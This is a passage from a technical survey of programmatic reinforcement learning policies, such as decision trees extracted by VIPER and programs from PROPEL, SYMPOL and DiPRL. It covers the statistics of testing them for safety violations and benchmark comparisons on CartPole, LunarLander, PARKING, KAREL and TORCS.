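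They also prove a bound for the weighted method. Over T steps, the imitator's shortfall in reward grows at most in proportion to T times its weighted training error, plus a smaller term. The corresponding bound for DAgger has an additional factor, the most reward a single mistake can lose. This can be as large as T in a task like CartPole, where dropping the pole forfeits all later reward. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the bound motivates VIPER but does not guarantee its performance.

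The experimental gain was large. On Atari Pong, the teacher was a network that plays from images, while the trees used a short list of positions and speeds. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each. Bastani and colleagues report the smallest tree that reached a given score:

| Score on Pong (maximum 21) | 0 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes with VIPER | 31 | 127 | 769 |
| Nodes with DAgger | 127 | 3,459 | 7,967 |

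The smaller trees were also quicker to check. Computing the local robustness of the 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per state, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree. In the table, raising the return from 20 points to a perfect 21 made the VIPER tree six times as large, so someone who needs a proof might reasonably accept the lower score.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the 9,757-node tree scored 4,014 points, about 96% of its teacher's return. Trees trained without a teacher performed far worse at the time. An older method called fitted Q iteration, which refits its tree repeatedly during training, averaged only 104 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 episodes.

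### When the program cannot express its teacher

Imitation works well when the program can reproduce the teacher's behaviour. When it can't, the program usually gets a lower return than the teacher, and researchers call this difference the distillation gap. *DiPRL* tested VIPER with trees limited to a depth of six, so each decision takes at most six tests. The trees matched their neural teachers on CartPole and slightly beat them on MountainCar. But in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the average return fell from the teacher's 0.97 to 0.55. In LunarLander, where the policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently on a pad, it fell from 283 to 164.

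The program that imitates the teacher most closely may not be the best program in the language. For example, a teacher might steer around an obstacle on the left or on the right, depending on details that the program cannot represent. The program whose actions are closest on average to the teacher's steers straight ahead and hits the obstacle. A program that always passes on the left drives much better, but plain imitation does not favor it because it disagrees with the teacher half the time.

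Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, responded by letting the teacher change along with the program. Their method, PROPEL, works with a mixed policy, in which a neural network f adds a correction to the output of a program π:

```
mixed policy:  h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s)

update:    hold π fixed and train f by gradient descent to lower the cost of h
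project:   search for the program that best imitates h, and make it the new π
```

The cost acts as a negative return, and λ is a small number that limits the correction. The update can use standard algorithms for neural networks because only f changes. The projection can use NDPS or VIPER. After each projection, training resumes from a policy that the language can express, so the next teacher stays close to the current program. In the obstacle example, once the program passes on the left, a small correction will refine that manoeuvre and is unlikely to reintroduce passing on the right.

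Verma and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds the cost of the best program by an amount of order

```
σ·√(1/T + ε) + β
```

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their systematic error, and ε the error of the projection. More rounds shrink the 1/T term, but the other two errors remain, so a poor program search limits the final result however long training continues. The errors do not build up from round to round. The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which real control tasks need not satisfy. It also needs a convex set of programs, which Verma and colleagues obtain by allowing random mixtures of programs. A verifier would normally receive just one of them.

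PROPEL's performance depended heavily on the policy it started from. When it started from a slow, hand-written PID controller that never crashed, its programs crashed less often than those of NDPS and VIPER on all five TORCS tracks. When it started from trained neural networks instead, it failed on several tracks. Some of its advantage therefore comes from human knowledge about how to drive.

### Training a tree by gradient descent

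Later work increasingly trained policies without the teacher. Trees are difficult to train directly with gradient methods because the output of a test such as ω > c jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is constant everywhere else. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to move c.

Soft trees avoid the jump between branches by sending each state partly down both, and they usually combine several variables in each test. To obtain an ordinary tree, the designer has to harden every test after training, which can change the policy drastically. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids this conversion by using a hard tree throughout training and approximating only the gradient.

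Each node holds a score for every state variable and tests the one with the highest score. For a variable s with threshold τ, the result of the test is

```
test = round( σ(s − τ) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

If s exceeds τ by 0.4, σ is about 0.60, which rounds to 1, and the state goes entirely down one branch. To compute the gradient, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ at that point, about 0.24. This method, called a straight-through estimator, lets training adjust the threshold even though the rounded output is flat. SYMPOL handles the choice of variable in a similar way.

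The rest of the training is standard PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO also trains a critic, a second model that estimates the future return from each state. The critic is not used after training, so Marton and colleagues left it as a neural network. Trees were less stable to train than networks because a change to the top test can reroute every state. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, ending with 128 times the initial amount.

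Marton and colleagues trained each method five times for a million steps and tested every resulting policy in five episodes:

| Average return | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar (continuous) | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Tree imitating the network, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Tree imitating the network, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
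| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |

When hardened, the soft tree lost 372 of its 500 points on CartPole and more than 1,000 points on Pendulum, where the policy has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. SYMPOL avoids this loss because the verifier receives the same tree that earned the return in training. Marton and colleagues describe this as the absence of "information loss", which refers only to the conversion. SYMPOL still scores almost 300 points lower than a neural network on LunarLander.

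They suggest that axis-aligned tests suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physics. This fits their results in grid worlds. In a grid world with lava to avoid, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the neural network scored 0.76. After pruning, the trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the imitating trees of depth 8, so proofs should require less computation. A million training steps took less than 30 seconds on average, about the same as for a neural network, although finding good training settings took another 60 trials. König and colleagues later used SYMPOL trees as the starting point for their safety proofs.

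### Settling on one program during training

Gradient training can also choose the structure of a program. A method from 2022, π-PRL, starts with a blend of programs of different depths. Wherever the grammar allows either an action or another if-else, the blend includes both options with adjustable probabilities. The conditions are soft as well. The resulting policy is a weighted average:

```
π(a | s) = Σ over structures ζ of  P(ζ) · π_ζ(a | s)
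```

This average is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the structure and the constants together. After training, π-PRL keeps the most probable structure, replaces the soft conditions with hard ones, and trains the resulting program further to recover any performance lost.

The recovery sometimes fails. *DiPRL* includes a test on Ant CrossMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The blend earned an average of 363, the extracted program −506, and the program after further training −224. DiPRL, which dates from May 2026, changes the objective so that the blend gradually turns into a single program during training. It adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the structures:

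```
H = − Σ P(ζ) · log P(ζ)

maximise:  return − α·(H − target)
```

Suppose three structures have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is about 1.03, and keeping only the most probable structure discards half of the blend. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.11 and the same step discards only 2%. The weight α rises automatically when the entropy is above the target and falls when the entropy is below it. The target is slightly above zero because forcing a choice too early can leave the learner with a poor structure that it can no longer revise.

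*DiPRL* also proves that the change in return from discarding the other structures is at most

```
Δ / (1 − γ) × H
```

where Δ bounds the difference in value between what the extraction keeps and what it discards, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99, the entropy has to be very small for this bound to be useful, since the multiplier is 100.

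The bound covers the choice of structure but not the hardening of the conditions, and one experiment shows that this omission matters. In HalfCheetah Hurdle, where a running robot has to clear obstacles, π-PRL had almost completely converged on one structure before extraction, yet its average return fell from 250 to −849. DiPRL avoided the problem on this task, reaching 724, but low entropy alone cannot explain why.

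The experiments used three training runs per task and 30 test episodes per run, on a server with 128 processor cores. Training took two million steps for CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, and four million for DoorKey and LunarLander:

| Average return | CartPole | Acrobot | MountainCar | DoorKey | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (PPO) | 500 | −62.6 | −98.6 | 0.97 | 283 |
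| VIPER, imitating that network | 500 | −67.8 | −97.1 | 0.55 | 164 |
| π-PRL, after further training | 500 | −89.4 | −171.8 | 0.66 | 257 |
| DiPRL | 500 | −79.9 | −110.8 | 0.95 | 260 |

DiPRL comes close to the neural network on the two tasks where imitation did badly. VIPER still does better on Acrobot and MountainCar, so a teacher remains useful when a small tree can copy it. DiPRL also loses some return by committing to one program. On Ant CrossMaze, its return was 220, compared with 363 for π-PRL's blend. Its language contains only if-else statements with linear conditions, so it cannot express a strategy that needs a loop or memory.

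### Language models that write and evolve policies

A search can also find programs without gradients or a teacher. *Scheduling That Speaks* does this for factory scheduling. At each decision, a program selects one of five established rules, such as "process the shortest job first". An outer search randomly mutates the program's structure and keeps the best program for the next round, while an inner search fits the constants by Bayesian optimisation. Limited to 100 training episodes, the search found programs that beat standard scheduling rules and neural schedulers. However, the search space was small, and people had already built much of the required knowledge into the five rules.

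In a larger language, most random changes break the program. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4o from 2024, to write and change Python policies for LunarLander. Each policy is a function that takes the lander's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contacts, and returns one of four engine commands. The model wrote an initial population of ten policies, and a simulator ran each for ten episodes to measure its average return. The model then received some of the better policies and wrote variations and combinations of them to replace the weaker ones.

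Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model, each with about 45 calls and five separate runs. FunSearch and EoH gave the model earlier programs but little information about how those programs had failed, and reached average returns of 9 and 6. EvoEngineer added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and reached 67. This feedback plausibly helps because it can show, for example, that a lander crashed from descending too fast. But returns varied so much between runs (the standard deviation for EvoEngineer was 56) that five runs are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

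A longer EvoEngineer run used about 200 calls and a million simulated steps, as many steps as the PPO network it was compared with. Its best policy was 59 lines long and had an average return of 144, against 214 for the network. Guo and colleagues emphasise the success rate, which was 70% for the policy and 60% for the network. They count an episode as a success if its return is at least 200, so a safe landing that wastes fuel can count as a failure. They do not say how many test episodes this comparison used. If it was ten, as in the search, the policy succeeded in one more episode than the network. The result still shows that a language model can produce a working controller without gradient training, and newer models would probably do better.

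LunarLander appears in all three recent studies, which allows a rough comparison of languages:

| Policy | Tests in the program | Training | Return | Network in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | one variable each | 1 million steps | −57 | 241 |
| Imitating tree, depth 8 (Marton and colleagues) | one variable each | imitates the network | −150 | 241 |
| VIPER, depth 6 (*DiPRL*) | one variable each | imitates the network | 164 | 283 |
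| DiPRL | weighted sums | 4 million steps | 260 | 283 |
| Best evolved code (Guo and colleagues) | mostly one variable each | 1 million steps, 200 model calls | 144 | 214 |

The language with weighted sums gives the best result, as the argument about diagonal boundaries suggests. But the two imitating trees use the same kind of test, and the deeper one still scored more than 300 points lower. The studies used different teachers, training data and software, which evidently matter as much as the language. SYMPOL's −57 is therefore not the limit for axis-aligned trees on this task, and one low score is not a good reason for someone who needs easy proofs to give up on them.

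GPT-4o could write almost any Python function, but the published excerpt of the evolved code consists of nested if-statements that compare individual variables with constants. For example, it fires the main engine when the lander is below a height of 0.2 and falling faster than 0.2. Converting that logic into an axis-aligned tree would be straightforward. Guo and colleagues describe the policy as verifiable but report no proof. The environment would probably be a greater obstacle to a proof than the policy, because a verifier would need a usable mathematical model of the simulator's physics, including the moment when the legs touch the ground.

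## Measuring return and violations on control benchmarks

The easiest way to gather evidence about a policy is to run it many times and count the failures. The scores in the previous section come from only five episodes per policy for SYMPOL and 30 per training run for DiPRL. Samples this small can roughly rank policies by average return, but they will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes.

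### A test protocol

A test can support a claim about violations if it follows a procedure like this one:

1. Fix the policy. Stop training, switch off random exploration, and keep the exact program that will run on the system, including the rounding of its constants.
2. Choose the specification, the distribution of start states and the number of episodes before looking at any results.
3. Draw each start state independently and run each episode to its end.
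4. Record the return, whether the episode broke the specification, and at which step.
5. Report the mean and minimum return, the number of violations, and a confidence bound on the violation rate.
6. Repeat the test for several training seeds and report each one separately.

A training seed determines the random choices during learning, and two seeds can produce very different policies. Running 100 episodes for each of ten seeds therefore does not give 1,000 independent tests. If nine policies never violate the specification and one violates it in every episode, the pooled violation rate is 10%, even though no individual policy has that rate.

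The mean return can look good even when some episodes go badly. The minimum shows the worst episode, but it tends to fall as the number of episodes grows, so it is meaningful only alongside that number. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a measure in between, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, where cost is a running penalty for unsafe behaviour. If 95 of 100 episodes have a cost of 10 and five have a cost of 200, the mean is 19.5, which meets a limit of 25, but the worst ten episodes average 105. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning limits only the mean cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, notes that its standard constraint on expected cost provides no guarantee about every individual run.

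### Bounds from a finite number of episodes

As before, a policy with violation rate p completes n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. After such a clean run, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Any policy with a higher violation rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The same equation gives an exact lower bound on the success rate after k successes in k episodes, which is 0.05^(1/k):

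| Episodes, all successful | 5 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate is at least | 54.9% | 90.5% | 97.0% | 99.70% | 99.97% |
| Violation rate is at most | 45.1% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.03% |

Five perfect episodes are thus compatible with a policy that fails almost half the time.

These are special cases of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also handles tests with some failures. The bound is the value of p at which the observed number of violations, or fewer, would have a 5% chance of occurring. One violation in 1,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.47%, and two give 0.63%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this method as a safe default for pass/fail outcomes because it is valid for any sample size. The textbook alternative, a normal approximation, is unreliable when the violation rate is near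 zero. After a run with no violations, it estimates a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, even if the run had only five episodes.

A bound on the mean return also has to allow for the returns that a test might have missed. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that needs no assumption about how the returns are distributed, apart from a lowest possible value a and a highest possible value b:

```
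true mean ≥ sample mean − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. For CartPole, with returns between 0 and 500, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 19 points. The margin can be much wider elsewhere. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy with an average return of 26 over 10,000 episodes and a guaranteed mean of −274. A margin of 300 points after so many episodes implies an assumed range of about 20,000, far wider than the range of returns the policy normally earns.

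### Task failures and safety failures

GS and colleagues ran their tests in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. They fixed each policy, drew fresh start states and noise for every episode, and ran 10,000 episodes per setting. Their policies were neural networks, but the method uses only inputs and outputs, so it would work equally well on programs. An episode counts as a task failure if the robot misses its goal and as a safety failure if the accumulated cost exceeds 100. A policy passes if the upper bound on the rate of either kind of failure is at most 5%.

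The table shows some of their results for a robot ant with a speed limit and for a car that has to reach a target. TRPO is a standard training algorithm, and the "penalised" version also subtracts the safety cost during training.

| Policy | Task failures | Safety failures | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | fail |
| Ant, TRPO penalised | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
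| Car, TRPO | 0% | 19.70% | 19.70% | 20.63% | fail |
| Car, TRPO penalised | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |

The first ant completes its task in more than 98% of episodes but breaks the safety limit in nearly all of them, so it would have passed a test of task success alone.

The last car's observed failure rate is below the 5% limit, but its upper bound is just above it. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of noise, which made it more likely that at least one bound would be wrong. They therefore divided the permitted error of 10% by nine, a step known as the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. Anyone who tests many settings or candidate policies should make a similar correction, even when it changes whether a policy passes.

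These bounds hold only for the distribution that produced the episodes. In a navigation task, GS and colleagues found that a penalised TRPO policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with random errors in its actions, and 68% with sensor noise of the same relative size. They trained only one seed per algorithm, so their results describe these particular policies and are weak evidence about the algorithms.

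### Six CartPole trees with near-perfect scores

In November 2026, König and colleagues compared test results with attempted proofs for the same policies. They extracted 21 decision trees with VIPER, using three seeds for each of seven size limits from 2 to 128 leaves, and trained 32 more policies with SYMPOL. From each group they selected three policies with an average return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. A policy that fails in one episode can still meet this threshold. If it scores 500 in 29 episodes and drops the pole after 200 steps in the thirtieth, its average is exactly 490.

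They then ran each of the six policies for 1,000 episodes and applied a verifier that follows all reachable states step by step. Average returns were close to the maximum. The verifier proved all six policies safe for ten steps, the horizon of the 2018 proof by Bastani and colleagues, but none for the full 200. For one policy, the proof reached only 27 steps. Higher returns did not correspond to longer proofs, even though CartPole's reward tracks the safety rule.

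Some of the "unsafe" verdicts could be false alarms, and the verifier sometimes ran out of memory before reaching a verdict. König and colleagues therefore looked for actual failures by sampling 100 million start states, and found them for two of the six policies, both VIPER trees. One, of depth ten, is the tree from the opening section that failed from only 12 of the sampled starts. They report neither a full safety proof nor a concrete failure for the other four policies, so it is unknown whether those are safe.

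The rare failure makes the limits of testing concrete. Its estimated rate p is 12/10^8, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷:

```
chance that 1,000 episodes reveal it:      1 − (1 − p)^1000  ≈  0.00012
episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it:    ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)  ≈  25 million
```

The failure rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 observed failures. A 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21 failures per 100 million, which puts the required number of episodes between 14 and 48 million. A fast simulator can run that many. On a physical cart, 25 million episodes of four seconds each would take more than three years of continuous running.

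Sampling found violations within 200 steps for 20 of the 21 VIPER trees, although many of those trees also had lower returns. If the remaining tree had no violation in 100 million episodes, its violation rate is at most about 6 in 100 million, after a correction for testing 21 trees. That is strong statistical evidence, but a small set of start states could still lead to violations.

### Directed search for failures

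A tester who wants to find a failure, and has no need to estimate its frequency, can do better than drawing start states at random. Falsification treats the task as an optimisation problem. The robustness value from the section on specifications gives the search a direction, since it measures how close an episode came to a violation:

1. Run the policy from some start state and compute the smallest safety margin during the episode.
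2. Change the start state slightly and run the policy again.
3. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk.
4. Stop when the margin is negative, or when the time runs out.

In CartPole, for example, successive starts might leave margins of 4, 2.5, 0.8 and −0.3 degrees. The last start is a counterexample that anyone can replay in the simulator.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) searches for failures at the boundary of the start set first by default, and ranked among the fastest of five methods at finding a first failure. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict which environments will make the agent fail, so the search can concentrate on those. It also identifies two ways to exaggerate a search method's success: failures recorded during training may no longer occur with the final policy, and a search that begins from known failures may merely find them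 again. Rerunning every case with the final policy and counting only new failures avoids both problems.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five search methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the comparison ran five times. The tasks were MountainCar with a variable start position, BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground, with 15 variable inputs) and the driving simulator CARLA, with 63. All the policies were neural networks. To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second policy succeeded under the same conditions. The table gives the average number of distinct failures for random testing and three of the methods:

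| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

On MountainCar, random testing did almost as well as the best search method because it spent no time choosing tests and so ran 40% more of them. Guided search helped more in the larger search spaces, although the CARLA results for MDPFuzz varied widely between runs. SeqDivFuzz found few failures but covered a wider variety of starting conditions on BipedalWalker and CARLA. A search method is therefore worth comparing with random testing before anyone relies on it.

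The share of failures in a directed search is not a violation rate. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests failed, compared with 1.8% of random tests, because QDFuzz was designed to search for failures.

A directed search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a random test that finds none. The 3/n bound requires independent draws from a stated distribution, which a directed search does not provide. The search may also have missed the regions where failures occur. Kang and colleagues found that the different methods discovered failures from almost entirely different initial conditions, so each method missed most of the failures the others found.

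Failures may be especially hard to find in decision trees. If the 12 failing starts of König and colleagues' tree all lay in one box with the same proportions as the start set, the box would span less than 2% of each variable's range. A tree's action jumps at a threshold, so the margin can change abruptly there, and the margins of nearby episodes may not show that a failure is close.

### PARKING and the choice of metric

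Even without rare failures, two reasonable summaries of the same test can favour different policies. In the PARKING task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars, which are 12 to 13.5 units apart in training but only 11 to 12 in the test. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* re-tests a 2020 method that learns finite state machines for this task. Such a program might drive forwards to the left until the car in front is too close, then backwards to the right, and repeat until the way is clear.

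The re-test compared 30 seeds of this method with 15 seeds of a neural network, each on 100 start states:

| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that solved all 100 training starts | 6% | 40% |
| Seeds that solved all 100 test starts | 6% | 0% |
| Mean success on training starts | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Mean success on test starts | 0.16 | 0.18 |

State machines do better if the criterion is solving every test start, but networks have slightly higher mean success. State machines also do better, by 0.10 to 0.68, on a third measure, the drop from training to test. But a policy can score well on that measure because its training results were weak. For example, a policy that always fails would have a perfect drop of zero.

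The 6% is two seeds out of 30. Those two account for a large part of the state machines' mean, since the other 28 solved only about 10% of the test starts on average. A team that can train 30 policies and keep the best would probably prefer the state machines, but a team that can train only one would have little reason to prefer either.

The evidence that the methods differ is weak. If two successes fell at random among the 45 seeds, both would land among the 30 state machines 44% of the time. Selection also weakens the guarantee for the two successful programs. A policy chosen in advance that solves 100 of 100 starts has a success rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence. For the best of 30 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers this bound to about 94%.

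### KAREL and the need for equal inputs

Differences in return can also come from something other than the form of the policy. KAREL is a family of grid worlds in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. In the 2021 paper that introduced LEAPS, a method for learning programs, programs and networks were trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested on grids of 100 × 100. The programs often still worked, while the networks mostly failed.

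However, the programs could sense only the robot's immediate surroundings, while one of the networks saw the entire grid. Local information is an advantage here because a robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn patterns that hold only in small mazes.

The re-test gave a simple network the same local sensors as the programs, plus its own last action. It needs the last action because a robot climbing a staircase can see exactly the same cells as one going down. These are the average returns on the large grids, where 1 is the maximum:

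| | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with local sensors and memory | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network with local sensors and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network generalised perfectly on four of the five tasks and matched or beat the programs on all five. Equal inputs were not sufficient, though, because the network with memory also had local sensors and still did badly. It was harder to train and often failed even on the small grids. A fair test therefore has to match the inputs and also make a serious effort to train both kinds of policy. (A re-test on TORCS, which belongs with the driving simulators, found a similar effect from changing the reward.)

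Results that favor programs need the same care. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* proposes a sparser maze, where following a wall no longer helps. A language model wrote a breadth-first search program that solved every test maze, while a network with memory scored about 0.1. But breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and the result comes from a single run of the program search.

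### The dispute over probabilistic guarantees

König and colleagues reject probabilistic guarantees in safety-critical use, and their own tree with 12 known failures is a good argument for that position. If a cart ran this policy around the clock in four-second episodes with random starts, it would drop the pole about once a year. The policy would pass almost any ordinary test. That failure rate is excellent for a toy but would be unacceptable for thousands of machines carrying passengers.

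Aviation regulators use failure probabilities, but with conditions. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, calls for failures likely to kill several people to have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. No single failure may have such an effect, however improbable. The guidance also says that numerical analysis alone is generally insufficient. It distinguishes equipment failures from design errors, which manufacturers should find and correct through a disciplined development process. A wrong threshold in a decision tree would be a design error, so a low failure probability would not make it acceptable.

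Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Fast simulation shortens the wait, but not enough. The 100 million CartPole episodes amount to at most 111,000 hours of simulated time, while the mean time to failure in their example is ten billion hours.

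One reason to use probabilistic guarantees is that disturbances such as wind or sensor error may not stay within known limits, which worst-case proofs usually assume they do. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) says that such limits are uncommon in practice and lead to overly cautious controllers. If a gust can be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, no policy can keep the pole up in every possible episode, so no policy can meet a specification that allows no exceptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about language-model agents, prefers yes-or-no certification where it is achievable but argues that sensor noise and changing conditions weaken any guarantee that comes from a formal model.

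There are also practical reasons to use sampling. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that sampling can treat the controller as a black box, whereas worst-case methods need known dynamics or additional mathematical conditions. GS and colleagues consider suppliers who will not reveal their policy. Black-box access matters less when the policy is a program its owner can read, although the environment may still have no usable model. Marzari and colleagues add that probabilistic methods scale better to large problems, but they accept that tests alone cannot rule out rare failures and list rare events over long horizons as an open problem for the field. Probabilistic guarantees can also be hard to understand. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on run-time safety controls, warns that its relaxed specification is unintuitive and may erode users' trust.

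König and colleagues' position is convincing for a deterministic simulator with known equations, where a proof is possible in principle and a hidden failure is clearly a defect. It is too strict as a general rule, because any error in the model carries over to the proof. Proof and measurement can also be combined. Suppose an engineer proves that a policy is safe whenever the wind stays below some limit, and measurements show that the wind exceeds this limit in at most one episode in 10,000. If the rest of the model is accurate, the violation rate is also at most one in 10,000, and the engineer can establish this by sampling the wind instead of waiting for the policy to fail.

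## Testing on driving simulators

The best-known evidence that programs handle unfamiliar situations better than neural networks comes from driving simulators. In the 2018 TORCS experiments, learned programs finished four race tracks they had never seen, while the networks they were trained to imitate crashed on all four. A 2025 re-test found that driving speed explains much of this difference. Newer work has moved to simulated city traffic, where a driver can break traffic rules as well as crash.

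### The 2018 races

Verma and colleagues trained drivers on two tracks, CG-Speedway-1 and the harder Aalborg, using the practice mode and 29 sensors described earlier. They trained the neural teacher for NDPS with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each driver raced three laps.

| | Network, Speedway | Program, Speedway | Network, Aalborg | Program, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
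| Average lap (seconds) | 54.27 | 61.56 | 109.66 | 158.87 |
| Reward per step | 118.39 | 115.32 | 71.23 | 54.91 |
| Standard deviation of steering | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance with 50% of readings blocked | 21 m | 1,976 m | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Distance with 90% of readings blocked | 17 m | 200 m | 20 m | 287 m |

The program took 13% longer per lap on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg, but it steered much more gently. Steering commands in TORCS run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.90 means the network had the wheel turned more than halfway for at least three-quarters of the race. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the commands, though, so a slow sweep from left to right can have the same value as a rapid wobble. The average change from one step to the next would measure smoothness better.

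For the blocked-sensor test, Verma and colleagues chose the engine-speed and TrackPos sensors because they knew the programs depended on them. With half the readings missing, the program drove 94 times as far as the network on one track and 21 times as far on the other. It still crashed in every setting, and on Aalborg it covered only 57% of a lap.

The simulator's limits on the controls may have helped the program cope with missing readings. If the engine is steady at 0.40 and a missing reading arrives as zero, the output of the acceleration program from the opening section jumps to about 21, which the simulator cuts to full gas. When the reading returns, the output drops to about −19.5, which becomes no gas. The car can apparently survive alternating between these extremes for a while.

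The best-known result concerns unseen tracks. The drivers trained on CG-Speedway-1 raced on CG track 2 and E-Road, and those trained on Aalborg raced on Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. The programs finished all four tracks, but the networks crashed after 1,608 metres on CG track 2, 1,902 on E-Road, 1,688 on Alpine 2 and 3,232 on Ruudskogen, just short of a full lap of 3,274 metres.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* averages these results over only three trained models per method. Under the bounds from the previous section, a method that fails in all three attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The experiment therefore does not rule out that networks usually transfer or that programs usually fail to.

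### PROPEL's larger comparison

In 2019, Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL with 25 seeds on each of five tracks, and also let the policy brake. They recorded the fastest lap time in each three-lap race and took the median over the seeds, counting a crash as an infinitely slow lap. The table shows the median in seconds, with the share of seeds that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means more than half of the seeds crashed. G-Track is probably CG track 2 from the earlier study, judging by the lap times.

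| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
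| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |
| PROPEL program, started from a network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |

The NDPS programs and VIPER's trees crashed exactly as often as the networks on every track, probably because they reproduced the failures of the networks they imitated. If a network never learned to finish a track, the program that copied it could not finish either.

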